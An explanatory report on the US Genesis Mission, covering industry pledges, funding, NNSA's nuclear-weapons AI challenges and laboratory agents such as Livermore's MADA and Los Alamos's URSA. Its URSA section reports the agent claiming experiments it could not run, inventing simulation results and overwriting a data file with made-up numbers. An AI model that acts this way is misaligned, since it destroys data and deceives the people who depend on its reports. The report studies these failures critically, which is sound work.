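The platform is unfinished, and the Department of Energy still describes it as something the mission "is building". Gil said in November that preparing old datasets for AI would still take a huge amount of work (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Researchers can get models and computing time through the platform, but a recorded demonstration is weak evidence that the whole cycle from proposal to experiment works.

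This version of the platform is unsuitable for Restricted Data because universities and businesses can log in. Several of the nuclear challenges require tools that work on both classified and unclassified networks. NNSA has not made public how much of a classified counterpart it has built.

### What the companies have offered

The Department of Energy (DOE) announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations on 18 December 2025. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as well as chipmakers, cloud providers and the data company Palantir. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), some already had projects with the department, while others had only answered a request for information. DOE also invited proposals for AI in national security, due in January.

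The Genesis Mission Consortium followed in February 2026. It matches companies with laboratories and universities, helps them respond to funding calls, and runs working groups on models, data, computing and robotics. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), it is administered by TechWerx, an intermediary that the nonprofit RTI International operates for DOE. By July its members included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and foundations (Department of Energy, 2026). The weapons complex and the AI companies therefore belong to the same consortium, but membership alone does not give a company access to classified work.

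Eleven companies promised the consortium $2.4 billion in tools and credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, Wilkinson reported. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026). That leaves about $400 million from the other six.

| Developer | What it has offered |
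|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million in October; in July, specific offers of coding tools, model use and early access |
| Anthropic | $150 million in October |
| Google | $150 million in October; $40 million in AI use and cloud credits in July; its AI co-scientist tool at all 17 laboratories since December 2025 |
| xAI | Signed a memorandum; no specific offer is public |

It is unclear whether the October sums include the earlier offers. OpenAI gave the most detail in July. It promised about 2,000 researchers $4 million of access to Codex, its coding agent, or roughly $2,000 each. It also promised $3 million of model use for two large projects. One would look for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures, and the other would map which scientific problems AI can already advance using existing knowledge and data, and which still need new experiments. OpenAI also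 offered selected laboratory staff GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, and advanced tools for defending computer systems.

### Why companies give away their products

Under ASCI, its supercomputing programme of the 1990s, DOE paid companies to develop what it needed. Companies in Genesis contribute first and hope for revenue later. *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, as saying that a company invests, accepts the opportunity cost, "and then the revenue will flow."

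Some of that revenue could come from DOE itself. AMD supplies the processors in Lux, and Nvidia's will run the next two supercomputers at Los Alamos. Scientists who learn to work with one company's chips or models are likely to ask for them in their laboratory's next purchase. DOE also required large teams applying for its main round of Genesis grants to have an industry partner. More companies than universities, laboratories or nonprofits took part in the first 278 winning projects, according to Wilkinson.

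AI developers have other reasons to contribute. They get feedback from laboratory scientists, as they did at the AI Jam in 2025, and good publicity if a project succeeds. Helping a presidential programme may also win them political goodwill, which Anthropic had particular reason to seek after its dispute with the administration. That last motive is an inference, and Anthropic was already working with the laboratories before the dispute.

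The gifts probably cost the companies less than their headline value. Companies can count credits at the price a customer would pay, while their own cost is mainly computers and electricity. In July OpenAI offered researchers up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million, a 75 percent discount. If $2.5 million covers the cost of running the models, OpenAI loses nothing on the offer and gains about 2,000 potential regular customers.

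When computing is scarce, however, each hour that a company gives to a scientist is one it could otherwise sell. 凤凰网 noted that cloud computing was already in short supply and that it was unclear how the companies would reserve any for researchers. Nvidia will spread its $1 billion over five years (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*), an average of $200 million a year.

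DOE's Model Access Gateway makes the department somewhat less dependent on any one supplier, because researchers can switch models without a new purchase. It offers less protection if all the credits run out at once. Replacement money would then have to come from a grant or from Congress.

### Three kinds of money

Announcements about Genesis mix sums that pay for different things. Adding them together would give a large total with little meaning.

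| Kind | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | $2.5 billion by November 2026 | Mostly computing, model access and other contributions in kind |
| Pledges by federal agencies | More than $5 billion, announced in July 2026 | Research awards, future funding calls, datasets and use of facilities |
| Appropriations for fiscal year 2027 | Undecided; a Senate draft has about $468 million | Money that Congress allows DOE to spend |

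The company total has risen quickly, from just over $800 million in July. The $5 billion figure comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), which does not break the sum down by agency. UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), a briefing from a group that promotes cooperation between universities and industry, puts "commitments" in quotation marks and notes that the commitments include future funding opportunities. Access to an existing dataset may be very useful to a researcher, but it does not fund salaries. It is also unclear how much of the $5 billion the agencies would have spent on similar research anyway.

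Appropriations are the smallest of the three sums and the one DOE most needs for staff and equipment. For fiscal year 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, which both chambers of Congress rejected. Wilkinson reported that in November the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft that capped funding for Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. That is 39 percent of the request, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different sets of offices.

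DOE is operating at 2026 spending levels under a stopgap law that expires at midnight on 11 December 2026. Funding will lapse then unless Congress agrees on a final figure or extends the stopgap. There was no public sign of a final agreement by 5 December. Stopgaps usually prevent agencies from starting new programmes, so another extension would hinder new Genesis projects more than existing ones.

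DOE has already spent or awarded money from earlier budgets. In December 2025 it announced $320 million, largely for national laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). A $293 million funding call in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. By October DOE had a portfolio of 297 projects at 369 institutions. That month it made $159 million in new awards for larger and longer projects (Graham 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

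Some scientists suspect that money for Genesis is coming out of other research. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, said in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be one part of federal research and cannot replace the work of other agencies. The scientists' suspicion is reasonable while DOE's total budget stays flat, because money for a new AI project then has to come from something else, even if no official moves it directly from an existing grant.

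### The nuclear weapons and security challenges

The original 26 challenges appear in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, which DOE published in February 2026. They range from fusion power to predicting water supplies. The last seven belong to NNSA:

| Challenge | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Nuclear threats and emergencies | A system that combines sensor readings, simulations and intelligence reports, so that emergency teams can respond in hours instead of days |
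| Historic nuclear data | Software that turns paper records of weapons tests and other research into searchable data |
| Experimental facilities | Agents that schedule experiments, adjust them as they run and compare the results with simulations |
| Weapon design and production | A shared digital model of designs and factories, so that laboratories and plants can improve a weapon and its manufacture together |
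| Proliferation | Models that search satellite images, sensor data and other records for signs of illicit nuclear activity |
| Production rules and safety | Language models and agents that read safety requirements and draft analyses and work plans, cutting planning and paperwork time by more than half |
| Attribution | Tools that trace nuclear material or the debris of an explosion to its source |

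The challenges on emergencies, proliferation and attribution aim to detect threats from others. The remaining four would speed up work on the American arsenal. DOE promises "a revolution in weapons design and production" from the design challenge and wants to deliver new weapons systems in a fraction of the usual time, which goes well beyond keeping old warheads reliable. Separately from these seven, DOE lists a challenge on materials for nuclear weapons. It includes AI agents that would invent and test ways to purify plutonium and pass only the best to scientists.

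In July, DOE and other agencies replaced the list with a set of 33 challenges. The new list, in DOE's *Genesis Mission*, merges several of the nuclear challenges and adds one on designing weapon components and complete systems, both conventional and nuclear. AI agents would turn a written requirement into a simulation, choose informative tests and sort the results for human experts. The stated aim is to cut development from years to months. Under the plan, engineers would still steer the process, but the faster it runs, the less time they will have to check each step.

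Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports two outside researchers' views on the original list. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law & AI, who used to work at Livermore, thought DOE was a sensible home for the programme because it already has the laboratories and computers. He also thought Genesis could direct scattered resources towards a common aim. But he saw more military relevance in the other 19 challenges than their titles suggest. Particle accelerators, for example, can help explain how particles behave inside a weapon, and advanced manufacturing has civilian and military uses.

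This makes it hard to separate Genesis into a civilian part and a weapons part, and means that faster civilian research may produce dangerous knowledge. Sokhansanj gave the example of synthetic biology that reveals how to make a biological weapon, and suggested spending some of Genesis's resources on countermeasures and cybersecurity. The order's vetting rules would help control who uses the platform, but they do not by themselves determine which results are too dangerous to publish.

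Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford University, regarded the nuclear challenges as the next step in a long history of computing. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told the magazine. He said the possible uses ranged from correcting the grammar of a nuclear policy memo to letting a machine decide on a launch, which he said nobody in government was proposing. He placed Genesis somewhere between the two.

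Lin's comparison fits the use of AI to speed up simulations, which weapons designers have relied on for decades. It fits less well where a language model would draft the safety analysis for a hazardous building. Earlier computers helped with the calculations, but people still had to work out the argument.

Lin's main worry was that people would treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth," particularly when assessing a real or possible attack. In the attribution challenge, for example, DOE wants to identify a bomb's origin quickly so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate. If officials trusted a wrong analysis, they could blame the wrong country. DOE does ask for measures of uncertainty and expert oversight in the original challenge, which are sensible protections if leaders under pressure have time to use them.

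### Programmes abroad

Britain and the European Union both started AI-for-science programmes in November 2025, with much less money than the Genesis Mission and no comparable nuclear weapons work. The British government's AI for Science Strategy has up to £137 million in funding and concentrates on fields such as medical research, materials and quantum technology. Britain's Ministry of Defence maintains the country's nuclear weapons through a separate organisation, whereas DOE is responsible for both open science and warheads. The British effort also involves Google DeepMind, which agreed in December 2025 to give British scientists priority access to some of its scientific tools and to open an automated materials laboratory in the country.

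The EU's RAISE programme began as a pilot with €107 million from Horizon Europe, a research fund that mainly supports civilian projects. RAISE brings together computing, data and researchers, and relies mostly on public money.

In June 2026, Japan became the Genesis Mission's first international participant through a $1 billion partnership, GovConWire reported. Japan has renounced nuclear weapons, so its part of the work is presumably civilian.

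## Aires Tide and machine learning in nuclear weapons work

In June 2026 NNSA announced Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle that the weapons laboratories designed with the help of AI and built with a 3D printer. It is not a weapon but carries sensors to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. Engineers used Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs OpenAI's o3, and El Capitan, Livermore's most powerful machine. In May they dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over an army range in Utah. NNSA (2026) described the result as "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing".

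NNSA also called Aires Tide the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission. But Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* dates the start of the work to October 2025, a month before the president launched Genesis. Genesis probably took over a project already under way.

Engineers used AI to shape the vehicle's interior, decide where to put components such as sensors, and improve the vehicle's resistance to heat and stress. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected an AI model to its simulation programs. If an engineer wanted a structure that held the payload in a certain place without overheating, the model ran simulations, compared the results and offered several options. Engineers would normally set up each of those simulations by hand.

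The team then printed the 11-foot body from Inconel, a heat-resistant alloy of nickel, chromium and iron. It printed seven pieces at once, nested inside one another, in less than six days.

### What the savings figures leave out

NNSA did not explain what it compared Aires Tide with when it called the project seven times faster. Sandia's release compares five months of work with the usual time of about two years, which makes the project just under five times faster. NNSA's figure may cover only manufacturing or come from a comparison with a different earlier vehicle. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the laboratory has data for comparing costs and times, but the laboratories have not published a breakdown.

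NNSA did not name the AI in its announcement either. That September, Brandon Williams, who runs the agency, described it in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) as "a frontier commercial AI model", licensed to the laboratories with safeguards configured for national security work. SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the project's tools. No OpenAI product has that name, so it most likely means o3. If so, Aires Tide is the most concrete public example of what weapons engineers have done with the copy of o3 on Venado, and they were still using it months after it arrived there.

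The most important omission is how much of the saving came from AI. If AI made the vehicle three times cheaper and printing made it five times cheaper, it would be 15 times cheaper overall, but printing alone could also account for the full factor of 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory credited 3D printing with making another test vehicle, a four-foot titanium one that flew on a rocket, quick and cheap to manufacture. Printing seven pieces together would have saved time on Aires Tide regardless of who designed them.

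The flight tests were also much slower than a real re-entry. The team dropped two smaller versions of the vehicle from a balloon and recovered one. Even without air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres a second. A warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7 kilometres a second, with some 250 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. The drops could test stability, sensors and the strength of the printed body, but not whether the vehicle would survive re-entry.

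Sandia National Laboratories described Aires Tide as a demonstrator that was "not for production". It was reasonable to build it quickly because engineers can learn from a test vehicle that breaks and print another. They cannot develop a warhead this way because they are not allowed to explode one to find out whether it works.

### Certifying a weapon without exploding it

Each year the directors of the weapons laboratories report on whether every type of warhead in the stockpile is still safe and reliable, and whether they need a nuclear test to be sure. They rely partly on a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Scientists divide the explosion into stages and work out the minimum each stage must achieve for the next to succeed. The margin, *M*, is the amount by which the expected performance exceeds that minimum. The uncertainty, *U*, is how far off the scientists think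 their figures might be. They want *M*/*U* to be comfortably above 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a primary must release at least 7 units of energy to set off the secondary, and simulations predict that it will release 10. The margin is 3. The prediction could be wrong by 1.5 units and the minimum by 1. If those errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is about 1.7.

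Now suppose the weapon ages. The predicted output falls to 9, and its uncertainty grows to 2 because nobody has ever exploded a weapon that old. The margin is now 2, the combined uncertainty is about 2.2, and the ratio is 0.9. The weapon may still work, but the laboratory can no longer be confident that it will.

The laboratory could raise the margin, for example by replacing a part, or reduce the uncertainty through further study. If new experiments and better simulations cut the uncertainty in the prediction from 2 to 1, the ratio rises to 1.4 with no change to the weapon.

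Machine learning can help with this by letting scientists run more simulations or learn more from an experiment. But a learned model has errors of its own. If scientists replace the simulation in this example with a model that could be off by a further 5 percent, the ratio falls only slightly, to about 1.3. If the model could be off by 20 percent, the ratio drops back below 0.9.

Knowing which of these applies is difficult. Scientists can measure a model's error on cases they have simulated or tested, but they have to estimate it for other cases. The ratio also leaves out any effect that nobody has thought of. The reliability of a high ratio therefore depends on the judgement used to estimate *U*.

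### Methods that predate frontier models

The laboratories were using machine learning for weapons work years before they had frontier models. In 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up the Vidya project to bring together several efforts NNSA was already funding. One of them dealt with a tedious problem in weapons simulation. Many programs divide a material into a mesh of small cells that move with it. When the material swirls, the cells can fold over themselves and stop the simulation. Designers prevent this by letting the mesh relax, but too much relaxation blurs physical detail, so they adjust the settings and restart until the simulation finishes. The Vidya team trained a neural network to predict when the mesh would tangle and relax it only where necessary.

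#### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a fast, learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. To make one, scientists choose which design features to vary, run the full simulation for many combinations of them, and train a neural network to predict the results. They leave some simulations out of the training and use them to measure the network's error.

One Livermore surrogate model predicts what happens when a copper plate hits a copper target at 2 kilometres a second. Four numbers describe the shape of the target's far surface, which determines whether the shock throws out a jet of metal. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full simulation takes about 30 minutes and the surrogate about 10 milliseconds, which is 180,000 times faster. The surrogate's average error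 was below 5 percent on designs it had not been trained on, though it may do much worse on designs outside the range of its training data.

Scientists needed 1,024 full simulations to train this surrogate, or about 512 hours if run one after another. Simulating every design directly would have taken less computation for a search that tries only 30. A surrogate is worth building when scientists expect to need thousands of predictions, as they do when estimating how small variations in manufacturing might affect a weapon.

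#### Inverse design

Inverse design starts with the desired performance and looks for a design that achieves it, whereas an ordinary simulation predicts the performance of a given design. The computer proposes designs, scores them, and uses the scores to choose the next ones. Surrogate models make this practical because the search can try thousands of designs in the time one simulation takes.

A thorough search can also mislead scientists, because it will tend to pick an unusual design if the surrogate greatly overestimates it. Menon and colleagues therefore recommend running full simulations of the best candidates.

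Scientists must also decide what makes one design better than another. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fusion capsule with the highest predicted energy may fail if its dimensions are slightly wrong. Human designers weigh several goals at once, but a computer search can do so only if someone specifies those goals.

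#### X-ray images of implosions

Los Alamos has a facility that uses giant X-ray machines to film imploding mock-ups of weapon parts. The mock-ups contain substitute materials, so there is no nuclear explosion. According to Scientific American, the Genesis challenge on experimental facilities is meant for work like this. Dickman (2025) reports in *What and Why* that Los Alamos is already bringing AI into its experimental work to choose better-targeted experiments and process the data faster.

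An X-ray image shows how much radiation passed through an object, but scientists want to know the density at each point inside it. Different objects can produce nearly the same image, and blurring makes them harder to tell apart. One approach is to simulate many implosions, calculate the X-ray image each would produce, and train a neural network to work backwards from image to density. Scientists can then calculate the image that the network's predicted density would produce and compare it with the real one. This check catches many mistakes, but it can miss a wrong density that produces the right image.

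#### Ageing and failing materials

Scientists predict how a material will age by measuring samples of different ages and fitting a model to the changes. They then put the predicted properties into a weapon simulation. Machine learning can find patterns in the measurements that a simple formula would miss. It is less useful for predicting properties at ages nobody has measured. For example, no laboratory has a century-old plutonium pit to measure.

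Published work on how materials break is further along. Los Alamos National Laboratory trained a model with 3 billion parameters on simulations of fracture in steel, aluminium, tungsten, shale and PBX, a type of high explosive. Earlier models typically had fewer than a million parameters and needed retraining for each material. The new one predicts where a crack will run and how long the material will last under stress. The results are preliminary, and the team found that much smaller models sometimes did well too. The laboratory mentioned weapons, fracking and geothermal energy as applications.

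None of these methods requires a language model. The field's best-known recent success came in December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. Scientists fired the laser at a capsule of hydrogen fuel, and the resulting fusion released more energy than the laser had delivered to the target. Shachar and colleagues write that such machine-learning models of physical processes played a role in that result. AIwire (2025) reported that Livermore had repeated it seven more times by June 2025.

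### Livermore's design assistant

Language models can do tasks around a simulation that used to need a person. Someone has to turn an idea into an input file, build the mesh, submit the job, notice if it crashes, read the results and decide what to try next. When Brian Spears of Livermore tested an early reasoning model, it could recommend the right simulation code but could not run it. Livermore's Multi-Agent Design Assistant, or MADA, divides this work among several agents. One prepares the mesh, another runs simulations on the supercomputer, and a third analyses the results and proposes new designs.

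The project dates to 2019. *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a designer gave MADA a hand drawing of a fusion capsule and a request in ordinary English. MADA wrote the input file and ran thousands of variations. That version used an open-source language model the team had fine-tuned on the manual for MARBL, a Livermore simulation code. The laboratory could therefore do at least some of this work without OpenAI or Anthropic, though its later studies used OpenAI's models.

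Shachar and colleagues used MADA to design a fusion capsule. The system trained a surrogate model on about 3,000 simulations that varied five features, such as the thickness of the capsule's layers. Training took about an hour on four processors. The language model then looked at graphs of the surrogate's predictions, much as a human designer would, and chose 20 new designs to try. After nine rounds, every design in the latest batch exceeded the ignition threshold.

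The ignition took place only in simulation. The team lists what it would still need for a real experiment, including calibrating the model with experimental data and working out how far the simulation differs from reality. Those tasks also take up much of the effort in certifying a weapon.

Menon and colleagues then tried MADA on three problems involving unstable boundaries between materials. A shock or strong acceleration can make small ripples in such a boundary grow until the materials mix.

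| Problem | Language model | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a boundary between metal and plastic smooth after a shock | o3 | 40 simulations, in two batches of 20 | Improved the score by 10 percent in about 40 minutes |
| Shape a copper surface to make the jet as small or as large as possible | o3 | About 30 to 40 surrogate predictions in each run | Found the smallest jet in all five runs, but not the largest |
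| Reduce mixing between a heavy and a light fluid | GPT-5.4 | About 1,800 simulations with ten variables | Planned and ran the campaign, with human approval before each follow-up study |

Menon and colleagues estimate that the first task would usually take an expert days. They did not time an expert doing it, but the estimate is plausible, because the expert would spend most of those days writing scripts and waiting to check results. The simulations ran no faster. The 10 percent improvement is in a score that combines the smoothness of the boundary with its speed, so it does not mean that a real capsule would perform 10 percent better.

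Minimizing the jet was the easy half of the second task, since a flat surface produces almost none and a physicist could have given that answer in advance. When MADA searched for the largest jet, it chose an alternating pattern of bumps and called it the "global champion", although better designs existed. Its explanation was clear and mostly right about the physics, which might make a designer less likely to keep looking.

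The third study is more like real design work. MADA began with 200 simulations spread across the possible designs and picked the two best, which differed in their initial ripple patterns and in properties such as fluid density. To find out which differences mattered, MADA proposed two follow-up studies that refined the winning designs and two that swapped their ripple patterns. A good graduate student might have suggested the same studies, but would have taken much longer to set up the 1,600 further simulations.

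These studies are about fusion, but they are clearly connected to weapons. NNSA's simulation programme, which grew out of ASCI, funds MADA. MARBL is a production code. The outside scientists who reviewed ASCI in 2003 named turbulence and mixing among the main weaknesses of weapons simulations. Buntz reports that Livermore wants a reliable high-energy fusion capsule for "national security applications". It is not publicly known whether MADA has been used to work on a warhead.

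### Los Alamos's research agent

Los Alamos has built a more general system, the Universal Research and Scientific Agent, or URSA, and released its code publicly. *URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that make plans, search the web, read scientific papers, and write and run programs. For difficult questions, one agent proposes an answer, a second criticises it, and a third, acting as a rival, looks for ways to beat it. The first agent then revises its proposal.

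The team asked URSA to design a five-layer fusion capsule for Livermore's laser. They gave URSA a published paper on a similar type of capsule and access to Helios, a one-dimensional simulation code. URSA's first design produced no fusion. The researchers then prompted it repeatedly for a higher yield, and it reached a near-optimal design in fewer than 10 simulations.

They compared this with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next design. Four searches began with 10 random designs, and the best of them needed 47 simulations to do as well. A search that began with 50 random designs needed more than 60.

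The comparison shows the value of background knowledge more than the language model's ability to search. URSA had information about capsules of this kind from the supplied paper and its training data, whereas the statistical method started with none. Commercial models are trained on much less material about nuclear weapons, because the best work is secret. URSA's advantage might therefore shrink on a warhead problem unless the laboratory supplied classified reports, which raises the question of whether a model may learn from such data. Running fewer simulations also matters less with Helios, a relatively simple code, than with a three-dimensional weapon code. If each simulation took a day on a supercomputer, avoiding 40 of them would be very valuable.

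Grosskopf and colleagues also published URSA's failures, which are at least as informative:

- When they asked it to find alloys for use at low temperatures, URSA planned to make and test samples, then reported that it had done so. It kept doing this after they told it that it could not perform experiments.
- When a fault prevented it from running Helios, URSA noted the problem, then produced a believable graph and an "optimal" design from invented data.
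- When its own program failed to read a data file, URSA overwrote the file with made-up numbers in the right format. The team had a backup.
- When a newer version of a software package caused errors, URSA installed an older one instead of correcting its program, which caused other problems later.

The invented Helios results are the most worrying for weapons work. Anyone who read only the final summary would have thought the optimisation had succeeded. A person could have found the problem by checking whether Helios had run, and the researchers recommend keeping a log that the language model does not write. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make such mistakes less often. The log would still be necessary, because rarer mistakes are easier to miss.

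Los Alamos has continued to develop the system. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a version of URSA with an agent for LAMMPS, a widely used program that simulates materials atom by atom.

### Maintaining a weapon and changing it

Most questions about an existing warhead concern small departures from something the United States has already tested. A part may have shrunk slightly, or a plastic may have become brittle. Scientists can compare their models with the original test results and ask how much difference the change makes. A surrogate is most trustworthy in these cases because they lie close to the data.

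AI can also help factories make the same parts more reliably. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a camera system that inspects 3D-printed parts layer by layer during printing. The laboratory demonstrated it on a component too large for an ordinary CT scanner. Better inspection does not alter the weapon's design, so it is among the least controversial uses of AI.

Mike Lang of Los Alamos hopes for safer explosives and components that are easier to make, which would protect the people who build and handle weapons. But a new explosive pushes on the plutonium differently, even if the rest of the primary stays the same. The laboratory would have to recalculate the margins, with more uncertainty because the old nuclear tests used a different explosive, and this can make the weapon harder to certify.

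New designs are even further from the test record. Williams lists better warhead designs, new materials and faster production as aims of Genesis. He also wants "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those the government has already scheduled, in time to influence adversaries' decisions. He argues that being able to produce such weapons quickly would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons of their own. This leaves open whether the weapons would be consistent with American arms control commitments.

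The same software can serve all of these purposes. Searching for a new warhead requires different physics and data from searching for a capsule with a higher yield, but the steps are similar. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says strategic planners in its weapons organisation want a "virtual design assistant" that would let one expert do more of the design process, with increasing automation by 2030. Jon Belof, who led MADA, argues that agents could let researchers examine hundreds or thousands of fusion concepts at once instead of three or four, Buntz reports.

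That would help most at the beginning of a weapons project, when designers are choosing between ideas. It would help less later, when they must show that the chosen design works. Experiments with real materials take time to build, and somebody still has to decide whether the uncertainty is small enough. Williams expects no "silver bullet" for the years of engineering that a thermonuclear warhead requires. The five months it took to produce Aires Tide are therefore a poor guide to how quickly the laboratories could produce a new weapon.

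## Classified weapons data: who may see it and whether models may learn from it

On 30 June 2026 NNSA announced that it had set up a cloud for secret nuclear weapons data with Amazon Web Services. According to NNSA (2026), this is the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for Secret/Restricted Data, which appears to mean approval for the whole weapons complex instead of a single site. Laboratories and factories will use it to share design software, run simulations and analyse data. It will also host NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission. NNSA did not name the AI models that will run there or say whether they may learn from the data.

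Restricted Data has three levels. Secret, the middle one, covers information whose release could seriously damage national security, so Top Secret weapons data has to stay off systems approved only for Secret. Even users with a Q clearance must have a need to know. This complicates the use of AI models, which are useful largely because they can draw on many documents at once.

### Eight decades of paper and film

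Many records of the more than 1,000 US nuclear tests exist only on paper or film. Los Alamos National Laboratory manages the country's largest repository of classified weapons data, according to its *WRS Capabilities Booklet*. The laboratory's holdings include papers from Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium pits in American weapons.

Los Alamos has built a chatbot called Terrier to search this material on its classified network. Bartman (2026), in *Fetching for knowledge*, reports that it covers more than two million documents, with more to come. Terrier's manager, Tiffany Clendenin, estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to index the whole collection. Software turns the scanned pages into text, and language models summarise them and pick out keywords, which weapons experts can review. Older text-recognition tools misread many pages, which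 left documents badly filed, so the team has been rescanning them with better tools.

The Department of Energy wants to do more than search the nuclear archive. Its plan for the archive, one of the original Genesis challenges, describes software that would turn old drawings into three-dimensional shapes ready for simulation and link them to the results of past tests. A designer could then check a modern code against a 1960s weapon without months of preparation. The linked collection would also be far more useful to a spy than boxes of unsorted paper.

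### Prompts, retrieval and training

A model can meet classified data in four ways, and they have very different consequences.

| Method | What stays in the weights | Who can use the model afterwards | How to remove the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: a user pastes text into a question | Nothing | Anyone allowed on the network | Delete the stored conversation |
| Retrieval: software finds documents and adds them to the question | Nothing | Anyone allowed on the network, if the software checks each user's right to each document | Delete the document from the search index, along with any conversations that used it |
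| Fine-tuning: further training on the data | Patterns, facts and sometimes exact wording | Strictly, only people entitled to see all the new training data | Return to the earlier weights and repeat the training without the document |
| Training from scratch | Patterns, facts and sometimes exact wording | Strictly, only people entitled to see all the training data | Train a new model |

When someone asks Terrier about a weapon, it retrieves relevant documents, answers from them and links to the originals. According to *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI* (Ham, 2026), the team can easily swap one language model for another because the knowledge is in the documents. In March 2026 the team expected to connect Terrier to Venado soon. If it has done so, OpenAI's o3 could be answering questions from the archive without having learned anything from it.

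A laboratory that keeps users' prompts can later train models on them. Grisham (2026), who co-leads the Genesis data team, describes a design in which the platform can store every "thought" and response, partly for "model refinement". If NNSA did this on a classified network, a secret that someone typed into a prompt could end up in a model's weights within months.

Training a language model from scratch on weapons documents alone is unrealistic. Sandia's first contribution to a joint laboratory model was about 150 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. A laboratory would normally start with a model that already handles language well, then fine-tune it. Laboratories do train surrogate models from scratch, but these fast approximations of physics simulations are much smaller.

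### What the laboratories have trained so far

Vox wrote that information from past nuclear tests "is now training data for artificial intelligence". The article does not identify a model trained on the records, and the sentence may only mean that scientists can use o3 to analyse them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Los Alamos has changed o3's weights using nuclear test data.

The laboratories have trained other language models. Los Alamos National Laboratory worked with Nvidia on one called Prospero, which they trained and fine-tuned on 1.3 million documents about fusion research. The three weapons laboratories together built a prototype called Chandler, after a city in Arizona. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) explains that each laboratory had useful data it could not easily share, so the team used a method called federated learning:

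1. Each laboratory receives a copy of the same model and trains it on its own data.
2. Each sends back its new weights, but none of its documents.
3. Software averages the three sets of weights into one model.
4. The laboratories receive the averaged model and train it again.

In the usual version of this method, each laboratory's weights count in proportion to its share of the data. Suppose one laboratory holds half the data and two others hold a quarter each. If their values for a particular weight are 0.30, 0.36 and 0.42 respectively, the new value is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.42, or 0.345. The software repeats this calculation for billions of weights.

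The team started from publicly downloadable Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and later added one from Nvidia. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes two sets of training data, one of about 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers and the other of the laboratories' own data. Training the 8-billion-weight model on the public papers took 45 hours in one place and 28 hours when the laboratories shared the work. The slides do not compare how well the two versions answer questions or give the classification of the laboratories' own data.

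Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation office, said the agency "is going to need" a lasting ability to train models on its classified datasets. His remark suggests that Chandler was preparation for classified training. In December 2025 NNSA also asked companies, in *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security*, what they could offer for fine-tuning and training models in classified settings, and how to combine general-purpose AI with the agency's data. The request shows serious interest, but not that any such training had begun.

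Smaller models probably already learn from Restricted Data, since the laboratories have used machine learning in weapons simulation for years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told computer makers that simulations will generate the training data for the vast majority of its AI uses, because many fields relevant to NNSA have no other source of sufficient data. About 1,000 nuclear tests are too few to train most modern models, but their results can be used to check models trained on simulations. A program that calculates how a real warhead explodes produces classified results, so a model trained on those results learns from classified data even if it is given no archived documents.

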